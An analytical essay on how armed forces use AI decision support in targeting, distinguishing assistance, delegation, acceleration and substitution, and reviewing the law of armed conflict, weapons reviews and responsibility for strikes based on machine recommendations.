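# Assistance, Delegation, Acceleration and Substitution in Military Uses of AI

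## What assistance, delegation, acceleration and substitution mean in military decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images, draft intelligence reports, propose targets, write plans and guide weapons. They describe most of these uses as decision support. An AI decision support system is software that describes, predicts or recommends for a human decision-maker and does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics argue that some decision support systems in practice make the decision, because the people who approve their output lack the time or the information to reject it.

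The argument mixes two questions that are easily confused. One is whether a person makes a decision with a machine's help or the machine makes it. The other is what happens to the work that people did before, which they may now do sooner or may no longer do at all. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, a 2026 article based on interviews with retired commanders in the US military news site Task & Purpose, treats speed and control as opposites in its title. (The kill chain is the process of identifying and striking targets.) David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told the site that the critical distinction is between AI that supports this chain and AI that controls it. He may well be right, but AI that speeds up the chain can fall on either side of that distinction. Software that finds a target in a minute instead of a day may give a commander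 more time to think about it, or it may bring in so many targets that nobody thinks about any of them.

### One strike, from first image to damage assessment

Suppose NATO is at war and a satellite image shows lorries backed up to a row of warehouses. An analyst suspects the warehouses hold artillery shells. The example is invented, but the steps between the image and a bomb are those Ekelhof (2018) describes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. For that study, she attended targeting courses and wargames and talked to more than fifty practitioners.

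Some decisions come before the image. The North Atlantic Council, made up of member states' representatives, has approved broad sets of targets, including military storage. The joint force commander, who is responsible for the campaign, has turned the council's guidance into objectives and tasks, one of which is to deprive the enemy's guns of ammunition.

Now the staff develop the target. Analysts study the whole supply system that the warehouses belong to and look for the point where damage would matter most, which can take many months. Other staff vet the intelligence to check that the warehouses really contain shells and that the shells are still there. Staff then validate the target by checking the proposed attack against the commander's objectives, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and by making sure that it will not interfere with other operations. The air component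 then nominates the warehouses. A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person or object, made before anyone approves the attack. A working group reviews the nomination and passes it to a board where legal and political advisers sit with the commander, who approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for example because there is too little intelligence.

Next, specialists choose the type and number of weapons and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian buildings. Software has helped with both jobs for years. Ekelhof mentions the Capability Analysis Tool, which calculates the effects of most non-nuclear weapons, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. The commander gives final approval and assigns the warehouses to the air component, whose planners repeat much of this work in finer detail. An aircrew then finds, fixes, tracks, targets and engages the warehouses.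 Afterwards, analysts compare new images with old ones. They can easily see a collapsed roof, but it is harder to tell whether the enemy's guns are firing less, and civilian harm may not be visible from the air at all. The analysts report to the commander, who adjusts the objectives.

The targeting cycle is the sequence of setting goals, finding and choosing targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. NATO doctrine divides it into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several national versions into four. The phases overlap, and the process can return to earlier ones. Forces acting in self-defence skip most of the cycle; a ship's crew under missile attack, for example, does not convene a targeting board.

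The person who releases a weapon joins the targeting process late. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Software that ranks warehouses for an analyst can therefore affect what an aircraft hits, even if the software has no connection to the aircraft.

### Four functions that a machine can take over separately

The cycle contains so many tasks that a strike has no single level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the warehouse strike, the first and last functions may be highly automated, with a satellite collecting images on an automatic schedule and a guided bomb steering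 itself to the coordinates, while an analyst interprets the images by eye and a commander chooses the target.

Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier devised a ten-step scale for such levels. Two neighbouring steps near its middle matter a great deal in the military debate. On the first, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, which military writers call having a human in the loop. On the next, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, which they call having a human on the loop.

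Blanchard and Bruun divide decision-support software into software that describes, for example by filtering and flagging reports; software that predicts, for example by forecasting enemy troop movements; and software that recommends, by nominating targets or proposing a course of action (a candidate plan specifying which forces do what, when and with which means). One product may do any or all of these. Describing and predicting are forms of analysis, whereas recommending is already part of selecting a decision.

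People tend to have more chances to catch an error in a description before a strike than an error in the choice of action. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point at a 2023 panel recorded in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). He said that when software detects objects in satellite images, human decision-makers receive the result and can catch mistakes, but that there is much less of a human buffer when a machine selects actions. In the warehouse case, the vetting staff can still catch the error if a program mistakes grain sacks for shells. But if a program puts the warehouses at the top of a strike list and shows only the ranking, there may be no one who checks for sacks.

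### Who decides: assistance and delegation

Assistance means that a machine supplies information or options and a person makes the decision on grounds they can examine and reject. Delegation means that the machine's output settles the decision, either because no person has to act or because the person who approves has no real chance to decide otherwise.

The test for delegation has two parts. If the outcome follows unless someone intervenes, the decision has been delegated, even if a supervisor is watching and can stop it. If the outcome waits for approval instead, the second part is whether the approver could have decided otherwise on the evidence shown. The commander's board could, because its members have seen the intelligence, heard a lawyer and can suspend the target if the evidence is thin. By contrast, an officer might see a map coordinate, a confidence score and two buttons, with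 the next coordinate already waiting. The officer can press "no", but has no reason to reject this target rather than the next one. Such approval is nominal, meaning that the approver lacks the time, information or freedom to refuse.

A decision can therefore be delegated to a machine even with a human in the loop. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned the 2023 panel against reducing the person to a "rubber stamp" in decisions that end a life. He said the person needs time to deliberate on the output and enough information to make a judgment in context. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, added that a user with one hour to decide will deal with the machine differently from a user with five. Military planners are considering much shorter intervals. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, considers a commander who has under 90 seconds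 to approve a strike recommended by AI, and reports finding no standard for that commander in published Australian doctrine. Even when there is time to choose, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, can further limit the person's choice.

*Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short, information is incomplete and the act is often irreversible. These conditions vary between strikes, and a planned attack on a warehouse leaves hours or weeks for second thoughts. Where the conditions do hold, assessing only the final approval will miss earlier stages, such as vetting and validation, when people could still have changed the outcome.

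A deeper objection to asking who decides is that people and machines share agency. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, holds that agency arises from their interaction and cannot be found by studying either alone. Klonowska made a related objection to the phrase "meaningful human control", which she said implies a person who judges independently of the machine. Both are probably right about how such decisions come about. An analyst who has worked with a ranking tool for a year sees the world partly through its rankings. But the test concerns the conditions of one approval: what the approver saw, how long he or she had, and what would have happened after a refusal. Applying it does not require dividing agency between person and machine. These conditions vary by degree, so some cases will be impossible to classify with confidence.

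### What happens to the work: acceleration and substitution

Acceleration means that people still do a task but a machine lets them do it sooner or more often. Substitution means that a machine does a task people used to do, and no person does it any longer. Telling the two apart requires defining the task narrowly, because people will still do "intelligence analysis" after almost any new tool is introduced, though they may no longer watch the footage from a particular drone.

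Some machine work falls under neither heading. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they didn't have enough analysts. A program that goes through this information doesn't replace anyone, since no one was doing that work before.

The two distinctions are independent, and all four combinations occur. For example, a search tool can let an analyst type a description of lorries near warehouses and find the relevant images in minutes instead of days. The analyst still judges the images, so this is assistance with acceleration. In another case, a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text, summarises the day's intercepted messages, and a commander reads the summary along with other sources before deciding. This is assistance with substitution,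 because the model does a task that an analyst would have done, but the commander still makes the decision, provided that he or she can check the original messages.

The remaining combinations involve delegation. An agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a new instruction for each. Suppose an agent in a headquarters allots tanker aircraft, fixes timings and discards options, and its choices enter the plan unless a planner objects. The planners still work through the same steps to check them, but faster than before, so the individual choices are delegated and the planning is accelerated. If every choice had to wait for a planner who could assess it, the same agent would be giving assistance. Delegation with acceleration also describes an officer who approves ten times as many targets as before with no real chance to refuse any of them, though the stakes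 there are far higher. A weapon that searches an area for enemy radars, picks one and attacks it unaided combines delegation with substitution, because nobody chooses the particular radar and nobody fires.

A commander may still make the decisions after software has replaced analysts, and a human may approve every strike even though people did little of the work that informed the approval.

No treaty or directive adopts these four words as a scheme. The line between assistance and delegation draws on Blanchard and Bruun, who contrast systems that support targeting decisions with systems that execute them, and on Klonowska's similar contrast, at the 2023 panel, between decision-support and decision-making systems. Acceleration comes from the military debate about tempo. Blanchard and Bruun treat speed as both a key reason for adopting decision support and a key source of its risk. The term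 "substitution" has a history in economics and in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, brought the economic version to military AI, pairing decision support with complements to human work and automation with substitutes for it. That pairing again conflates the two questions, because the machine-written summary is decision support for the commander but a substitute for the analyst.

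### Why the type of system does not settle the matter

Classifying systems by type, so that decision support assists and autonomous weapons take the decision, would be simpler than applying these tests, and Blanchard and Bruun's comparison shows its appeal. Autonomous weapons work only in the phase of the cycle when forces carry out the attack. Decision support can be used in nearly every phase, although its use in setting overall goals is still more aspiration than practice. An autonomous weapon applies a general decision that people made in advance, such as what type of target to attack, to the particular objects it encounters, whereas the user of decision support makes the particular decision. Accidental harm therefore happens in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision support system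 harms someone only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

Blanchard and Bruun then show that the division does not hold for the MIM-104 Patriot, a US air-defence missile system. In manual mode the system detects and selects a target, and the operator has to engage it. In auto-fire mode the same system engages the target itself. In terms of the four functions, the machine acquires and analyses the information and proposes a target in both modes, but in auto-fire mode it also carries out the execution, so the outcome no longer waits for a person. Even manual mode does not guarantee assistance, since an operator with a few seconds and one symbol on a screen might fail the second part of the test.

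A person can also approve a system's actions before there is any particular threat to consider. Ekelhof describes aircraft whose crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, after which the electronic defences respond to jamming on their own, up to releasing decoy flares.

Blanchard and Bruun worry more about movement in the other direction. If operators approve recommendations passively, a decision support system becomes what they call a de facto autonomous weapon, even though nobody has built or bought a weapon. They identify three factors that push a system one way or the other. The first is operating conditions, including how cluttered the area is and how many civilians are in it. The second is affordances, meaning what the hardware and software make possible, above all whether the software links directly to a weapon. In some experimental programmes, it can already cue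 one automatically. The third is the control architecture, which determines who may authorise what, and with how much automation. A headquarters can change any of these without altering the software that produces the recommendations.

The type of system still matters for other purposes. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI by what it is for. Their categories include intelligence processing, target nomination, maintenance and office work, as well as weapons with autonomy for the last stretch of flight, for a whole mission or in swarms. They argue that criticism of one type often does not apply to another, and concerns can differ even within intelligence processing. Clearview AI's face recognition raises concerns about bias linked to appearance. Primer's software for analysing intercepted speech raises almost none of those, but it may flag a harmless local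 idiom as suspicious. Target nomination also lets people offload the choice of whom to kill, a problem largely absent from intelligence processing. For last-stretch autonomy, the main concern is whether the weapon reliably hits its intended target.

A critic can use Wood and colleagues' classification to work out which faults to look for, but not to establish who made the decision in a given case. Wood and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that they leave out particular deployments for reasons of length and that context usually matters more than the system to whether a use is permissible.

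### Can a machine replace one part of a decision?

Substitution, as defined above, applies to a single task. Two bodies of research give different reasons to doubt that machines replace people in any larger sense.

Drawing on economics, Goldfarb and Lindsay say that a decision consists of data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, and they regard nearly all the recent success of AI as success in prediction. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or deciding what is worth having and what it is worth risking. When a good becomes cheaper, its complements become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. By making prediction easier, AI should therefore raise the value of judgment. In the warehouse case, software may estimate an 80 percent chance that the building holds shells. Whether 80 percent is enough when there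 is a school across the road is a question of payoffs, and if the tool produces fifty such estimates a day, each one requires its own judgment.

Goldfarb and Lindsay do allow exceptions. If people can state in advance exactly which action should follow from which prediction, a machine can act without a new human judgment in each case. This also tends to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. Where people cannot do so, more of the judgment falls to junior personnel, who have to weigh each prediction as it arrives. They sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment. Full automation suits tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics. It is dangerous where goals are clear but data is sparse, because a machine will pursue its goal even when its prediction is wrong, and may fire on noncombatants. Intelligence and planning have plentiful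 data but require hard judgments, so they suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command stay with people because the data is poor and the judgments are hard. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment*, concludes that AI is "not a simple substitute for human decision-making".

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, would object to an earlier step, the division of the work into parts. They criticise the practice of dividing jobs by lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", hence MABA-MABA. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces these lists to Paul Fitts's work of 1951. Dekker and Woods hold that such allocation fails because automation changes how people do their jobs and requires them to adapt their skills and habits. Human factors researchers call the belief that automation only shifts work between people and machines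 the substitution myth. An abstract in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* rejects this belief because moving work from a person to a machine creates the further work of supervising the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose four functions might look like another such list, also say that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

Both positions hold that people remain important, but they differ on whether an organisation can hand prediction to a machine and keep the judgment it had before. The economic argument assumes that prediction and judgment can be separated, at least roughly. If Dekker and Woods are right, the two are harder to separate than they look. An analyst who has spent years searching raw images learns what an ordinary warehouse looks like and uses that knowledge to assess an unusual one. A successor who has only ever checked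 the software's labels may be a worse judge. The human factors argument seems stronger on this point, though it rests on general claims about automation and does not measure how much skill analysts lose by using a given tool.

"Substitution" is still a useful word despite this critique. If nobody writes the daily summary any longer, the machine has replaced people at that task, even if three of them now spend their mornings checking summaries. But it doesn't follow that the rest of the headquarters works as before with one job fewer. Lindsay (2023) similarly concludes that whole armed forces that adopt AI are likely to add institutional processes to make it work, and he counts unmanageable administrative complexity among the unintended consequences.

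The economic argument also has a gap. An armed force needs more judgment when judgment becomes more valuable, but it will not necessarily get more. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from a University of Pennsylvania institute, describes how users could hand technical detail to the machine and spend more of their time on higher-level choices, including compliance with the laws of war, but adds the proviso "in a perfect world". An armed force could equally use the time it saves to strike more targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves call the overall effect of cheaper prediction on decision-making "indeterminate", in a passage from their later article that the website OODA Loop reproduces.

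## What law and ethics require of people who rely on machine output

The law of armed conflict requires checks before an attack, and a commander who has more time can make more of them. An armed force that saves time with software is therefore not entirely free to choose how to use that time. The most detailed version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that mainly governs wars between states. It contains nothing on how far people may rely on a machine when they make the checks.

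### The rules before an attack

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An object's status can change within a day. The warehouses in the earlier example are a lawful target while they hold shells, but probably not once the enemy has removed the shells and a relief agency has moved in.

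If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat the person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack, even on a confirmed military objective, if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, so the number of people a strike actually kills, even if it is zero, does not determine whether the strike complied.

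Article 57 adds precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch a disproportionate attack. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

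The phrase about planning and deciding covers more people than the officer who gives final approval. Some states declared on joining the Protocol that certain precautions concern only commanders above a particular level. A speaker whose remarks appear in a paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) saw no basis for that limit in the text, and held that anyone with the authority and practical ability to take a precaution must do so, up to the attack and sometimes during it. If that is right, a vetting officer who learns that a program's training images came from another country cannot leave the problem to the commander's board.

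Some lawyers conclude that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify whether a person or a machine must do it. Nothing in the article requires a human being to look at each target, which supports their reading. But a legal duty must fall on someone who can breach it, and those who plan and decide on attacks are people. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools for parts of the judgments the law demands, but must still be able to reasonably foresee and control what their weapons do. Participants in the international debate on autonomous weapons have barely discussed how far someone may rely on a probabilistic recommendation.

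### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Both must still follow customary international law, the rules that states generally observe and accept as law. In its study of custom, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) matches the parts of Article 57 to seven rules, including the duties to verify targets, to call off unlawful attacks and to warn civilians. Custom also matters in wars against armed groups, to which most of the Protocol does not apply. In those wars too, according to the ICRC, parties may target only fighters and those civilians who are directly participating in hostilities.

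The US government has questioned the method behind the ICRC's study. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a 2011 yearbook review of official US documents, found no single authoritative list of the provisions that the United States accepts as custom. In its Law of War Manual, the United States does accept distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Schoettler, writing on a Georgetown University law site, notes that the manual's references to custom generally repeat longstanding government positions, so they are better evidence of what the United States accepts than of what other states accept.

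The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense's law of war manual denied that customary international law contained a presumption of civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, recounts that leading experts called this a "clear error". According to another post from the institute, the manual's drafters had worried that a presumption would encourage fighters to shelter among civilians. The manual was revised in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. In announcing it, the department said that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they had.

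The revision affects how a US commander should treat a target nominated by a machine. In doubtful cases, the older text left room to act on whatever information was available, which could include an unexplained score. Under the newer text, the commander starts by presuming that the person or object is protected and needs information strong enough to overcome that presumption.

Israel's Supreme Court treated the proportionality rule as customary international law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It also required the army to have thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities. Both rules therefore apply to Israel's later use of target-nomination software in Gaza.

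### The reasonable commander

Commanders decide with incomplete information, and the law judges them on what they knew or could have found out. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, on the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, if that person made reasonable use of the available information. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. The standard allows for honest mistakes, but it does not excuse a commander who failed to ask an obvious question when someone reachable by radio could have answered it.

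A machine's output is part of the information available to a commander, so the commander can misuse it by ignoring a reliable warning or by accepting a recommendation without any idea of what it is based on.

Dorsey worries mainly that software will reduce proportionality to arithmetic. She sees a precedent in the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number that the United States and some of its allies have used in targeting. If planners expect fewer civilian deaths than the cut-off, a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. The cut-off formally determines only who must approve a strike. It becomes dangerous when that person treats it as the legal limit, since three expected deaths may be excessive for a minor target and lawful for a major one. Dorsey also warns of anchoring, in which an early estimate pulls later judgments towards it. A commander who has seen "two civilians"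 on a screen may stay close to two even after new reports suggest ten.

She is right that there is no fixed rate for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, but numbers can still inform the decision. A commander needs some estimate of how many people are in a building, and a good program may supply a better one than a tired staff officer. Relying on that estimate becomes a problem if nobody then considers what the attack is worth.

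### A target with a score of 90 percent

Suppose a program marks a house on the edge of a town as an enemy drone control post. It shows the commander an image, a map coordinate and a confidence score of 90 percent.

A confidence score is a number that a program computes from its input using patterns learned from training examples. At best the score is calibrated, which means that in tests about nine in ten of the objects scored at 90 percent were what the program took them for. A calibrated score gives the commander a good reason to look at a house scored at 90 percent before one scored at 40 percent. Many programs' scores are not calibrated, and a score may also refer to something narrower, such as whether the object on the roof is an antenna.

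The score also does not show how often the program errs in this particular town. Suppose its maker reports that it finds 90 percent of drone posts and wrongly flags only 2 percent of ordinary houses. In a town with ten posts and 990 ordinary houses, it will flag nine posts and about twenty houses, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. In an abandoned front-line village where fifty of a hundred houses are posts, it will flag forty-five posts and one ordinary house, so about 98 percent of its flags are correct. The same program's flags are more reliable in the village because drone posts are more common there. A commander who knows only the maker's figures cannot tell which of these situations applies.

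Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, adds that some systems keep learning from incoming data, so an advertised success rate measured last month may no longer hold. She also describes how a program could generalise from one ambulance that enemy fighters misused and treat every ambulance as a target. Errors of that kind cluster wherever the misleading feature is common.

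Even a score of 100 percent would not replace the proportionality assessment, because the score contains no information about a family in the cellar or a clinic next door. It also contains no information about military advantage, which depends on what the drones from this post are doing today and what the commander plans for tomorrow.

The Protocol contains no percentage, so it is disputed whether a true 90 percent would be enough for distinction. Rules of engagement commonly require positive identification, which Viveros Álvarez explains as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. Britain declared on ratification that it reads the presumption about persons as applying only if substantial doubt remains after the commander's assessment. A one-in-ten chance of bombing somebody's home seems like substantial doubt if another look would remove it. Many military lawyers would probably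 take a different view of the same odds in a firefight with the drones already in the air.

With two minutes, the commander can have someone look at the image, check the coordinate against the list of protected sites, and ask how old the data is and whether anything besides the program supports the identification. If a surveillance drone is already overhead, its operator can look for children or for washing on a line. The Cove proposes five questions for a legal officer, including whether evidence independent of the AI can distinguish the target as lawful, where the data came from and whether the model has recently been updated, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. In its scenario, the score is 0.94 and the lawyer has thirty seconds to advise, but a partner's intelligence cell has already spent sixteen hours studying the target. Ninety seconds are a last check after that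 much work, but they are the only check if the program produced the coordinate a moment ago.

With two hours, much more is feasible. A second aircraft can photograph the house from another angle, and analysts can watch who comes and goes. They can compare the program's result with intercepted signals it did not use and check whether its earlier flags in this town were correct. Specialists can estimate the harm to neighbours. The commander can then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the street is empty, give a warning, or attack the relay mast on the hill instead.

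How much checking is feasible depends partly on the reason for the deadline. If the enemy is about to launch, the commander may have only two minutes. But if the deadline exists because forty more nominations are waiting, the commander could make time by attacking fewer targets, and it is hard to see why a self-imposed queue should reduce what is feasible. In either case, if serious doubt remains after the feasible checks, the presumption of civilian status applies to the house, even if time has run out.

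### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Legal review could reveal many of these problems before anyone uses the software. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers decision-support software is unsettled.

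According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC regards software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare and software that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare, so both would need a review. Viveros Álvarez argues that decision support deserves the same rigour as any weapon, because it affects decisions to apply force at several levels. Dorsey and Bo (2025) support this position in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, arguing from reported Israeli practice that such systems have entered the identification, selection and nomination of targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement there. A review of the bomb alone would miss these effects, since a bomb that works perfectly can still be aimed at the wrong house.

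The case against requiring weapons reviews for decision-support systems begins with the wording of the article, because these systems apply no force. Maps, binoculars and staff manuals also influence how forces use weapons, and they do not undergo weapons reviews. If influence were enough to require a review, the duty would have no obvious boundary, and reviewers might be overwhelmed by tools as ordinary as spreadsheets. The lawfulness of a recommendation also depends on what people do with it in a particular attack, which Article 57 already governs.

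It seems possible to distinguish programs by how they affect the use of force. A program that nominates targets or can cue a weapon shapes the use of force in a regular and testable way, while a spreadsheet of fuel deliveries does not. The arguments for reviewing the targeting and cueing programs are stronger, however one interprets the word "method". Reviewers can test error rates on the expected terrain. They can also make approval conditional on showing users the underlying evidence or on a minimum time for each target, though they cannot find out in advance whether an officer on a night shift will use that time.

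Software also changes after its review. The Cove suggests that the Australian armed forces publish a rule for when updating, retraining or replacing the model requires a new review. Viveros Álvarez doubts that even thorough reviews would be enough for systems that armed forces are in effect testing in the field. Article 36 does not bind the United States, which reviews new weapons under its own policy and would have to decide for itself whether a nomination program counts as a new weapon.

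### Who answers for an unlawful strike

If the commander approves the strike after a glance at the score and the house turns out to be a family's home, two kinds of legal responsibility are at issue, each with different rules.

Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and, if the case demands, liable to pay compensation. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, contains the same rule. Nobody has to show which officer, analyst or programmer made the mistake, but there must still be a breach. The state has broken a rule if its staff skipped feasible verification, but it may not have if they took every feasible precaution and the family still died.

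A state therefore remains responsible for an attack when it delegates work to a machine, because its forces chose to act on the machine's output. A procedure that leaves no time for verification may make the breach easier to prove, because the people who designed the procedure also planned the attacks that used it. But the evidence may still be hard to obtain. Blanchard and Bruun note that it may be difficult to reconstruct why a system produced a given output, and that this difficulty can begin early in the targeting cycle, long before anyone considers a strike.

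Individual criminal responsibility requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Protocol, "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach, and so a war crime, as is launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The judges in *Galić* held that wilfulness includes recklessness but not negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise.

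The officer who approved the strike believed that the house was a drone post. He or she may have been careless, but carelessness is not a war crime. It would be different if the officer had learned that most of the program's flags in this town were wrong and approved the strike anyway. Delegation makes such knowledge less likely, because the officer sees only a coordinate and a score. This removes much of the basis for finding the officer reckless and convicting him or her.

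Prosecutors could also pursue superiors under Article 86, which makes them responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. This might apply to a general who has read reports of wrong flags and leaves the two-minute limit in place. But the breach must be a subordinate's, and a program does not count as a subordinate. The prosecution would therefore have to rely on the officer's failure to verify, which a court might well treat as a disciplinary matter. National military law can also punish negligence, and may be a more realistic way to punish nominal approval.

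### Blame that finds nobody, or the wrong person

Philosophers described a version of this problem before armed forces had the software. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers a weapon that chooses its own targets in ways neither its programmers nor its commander can predict, and then commits what would be a war crime. The programmers could not foresee the choice and may have disclosed the risk. The commander ordered the deployment but not the crime, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that no one could fairly be held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. He argues that using such weapons is therefore wrong, because just conduct in war requires that someone can be held responsible.

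One reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk and can answer for it, like someone who fires inaccurate artillery near a village. The reply has force, but it makes the commander responsible for taking the risk, not for the particular killing. The gap in responsibility should be smaller with decision support, since a person approves each target, but it opens again if the approval is only nominal.

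In practice, somebody usually gets the blame when an automated system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in such systems, including the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Elish argued that human operators can absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if they had limited control over what it did, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Public attention settled on the Air France crew's errors, although they had to take over from an autopilot that disconnected in a storm, with unreliable speed readings, after a career in which automation had done most of the flying.

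Sparrow's and Elish's arguments are more compatible than they first appear. If no one can fairly be blamed, it is convenient to blame the nearest person whose name is on the form, such as an officer who approves machine nominations every two minutes. This is a reason to be suspicious when an armed force cites its human in the loop as proof of accountability. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze similarly argues that a person's presence guarantees neither involvement nor judgment suited to the context.

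Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for real control. The tracking condition requires the system as a whole to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for the results.

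In the example of the house, tracking fails if a school opens next door and neither software nor a person checking lowers the target's priority. Tracing fails if the officer doesn't understand the score and the engineers who do understand it consider its use the army's responsibility. Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. A closely tested defence against incoming missiles might meet both while acting alone, whereas both might fail in a headquarters where people approve every recommendation without scrutiny. On this account, then, whether a machine assists people or acts by delegation doesn't determine whether they have meaningful control over it. The account is more useful for designing an institution than for judging a single strike, because people in a war disagree about what the "relevant moral reasons" are.

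### Whether a commander ought to rely on a better machine

But caution about machines can also lead to deaths. A commander ought to spare civilians as far as the mission allows. If a machine identifies targets more accurately than the commander's staff, following it spares more civilians. Overruling it because a human decision feels more responsible would then mean accepting extra deaths to ease the commander's conscience. Meerveld and colleagues (2023) express this view in the title of their article, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*, and even Dorsey grants that such tools can in some cases help to protect civilians.

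Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and consulting a proven program already running in the headquarters is plainly feasible. A commander who switches it off out of distaste might fail the reasonable-commander standard.

Suppose that the staff wrongly identify ten houses in a hundred and the program five. Following the program halves the mistakes. Letting officers overrule it helps only if they can tell when it is wrong, and if their instincts are no better than the staff's record, overruling may bring the rate back towards ten. The argument therefore supports deferring to the program, not just consulting it, unless there is evidence that human corrections improve the result. The commander would then have good reasons to move from assistance towards delegation.

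A program's accuracy on last year's images from another front does not show that it is better than human staff on this one. It should also be compared with staff who use it carefully, since they may do better than either the program or the staff alone. Nor does a lower error rate guarantee fewer victims, because the program may make more strikes possible. At a 5 percent error rate, three hundred strikes hit fifteen wrong houses, while slower staff with a 10 percent error rate would have hit ten in a hundred strikes. Anyone who defends reliance on the program by counting lives has to count them over the whole campaign, including those lost in attacks that would not have happened without it.

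The argument also applies only to questions whose answers can be checked. People can find out afterwards whether a house was a drone post, but they have no comparable way to check whether four deaths were excessive, so no record could show that a machine is better than people at judging proportionality. Some critics go further and argue that a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity however accurate it is, an objection aimed mostly at autonomous weapons.

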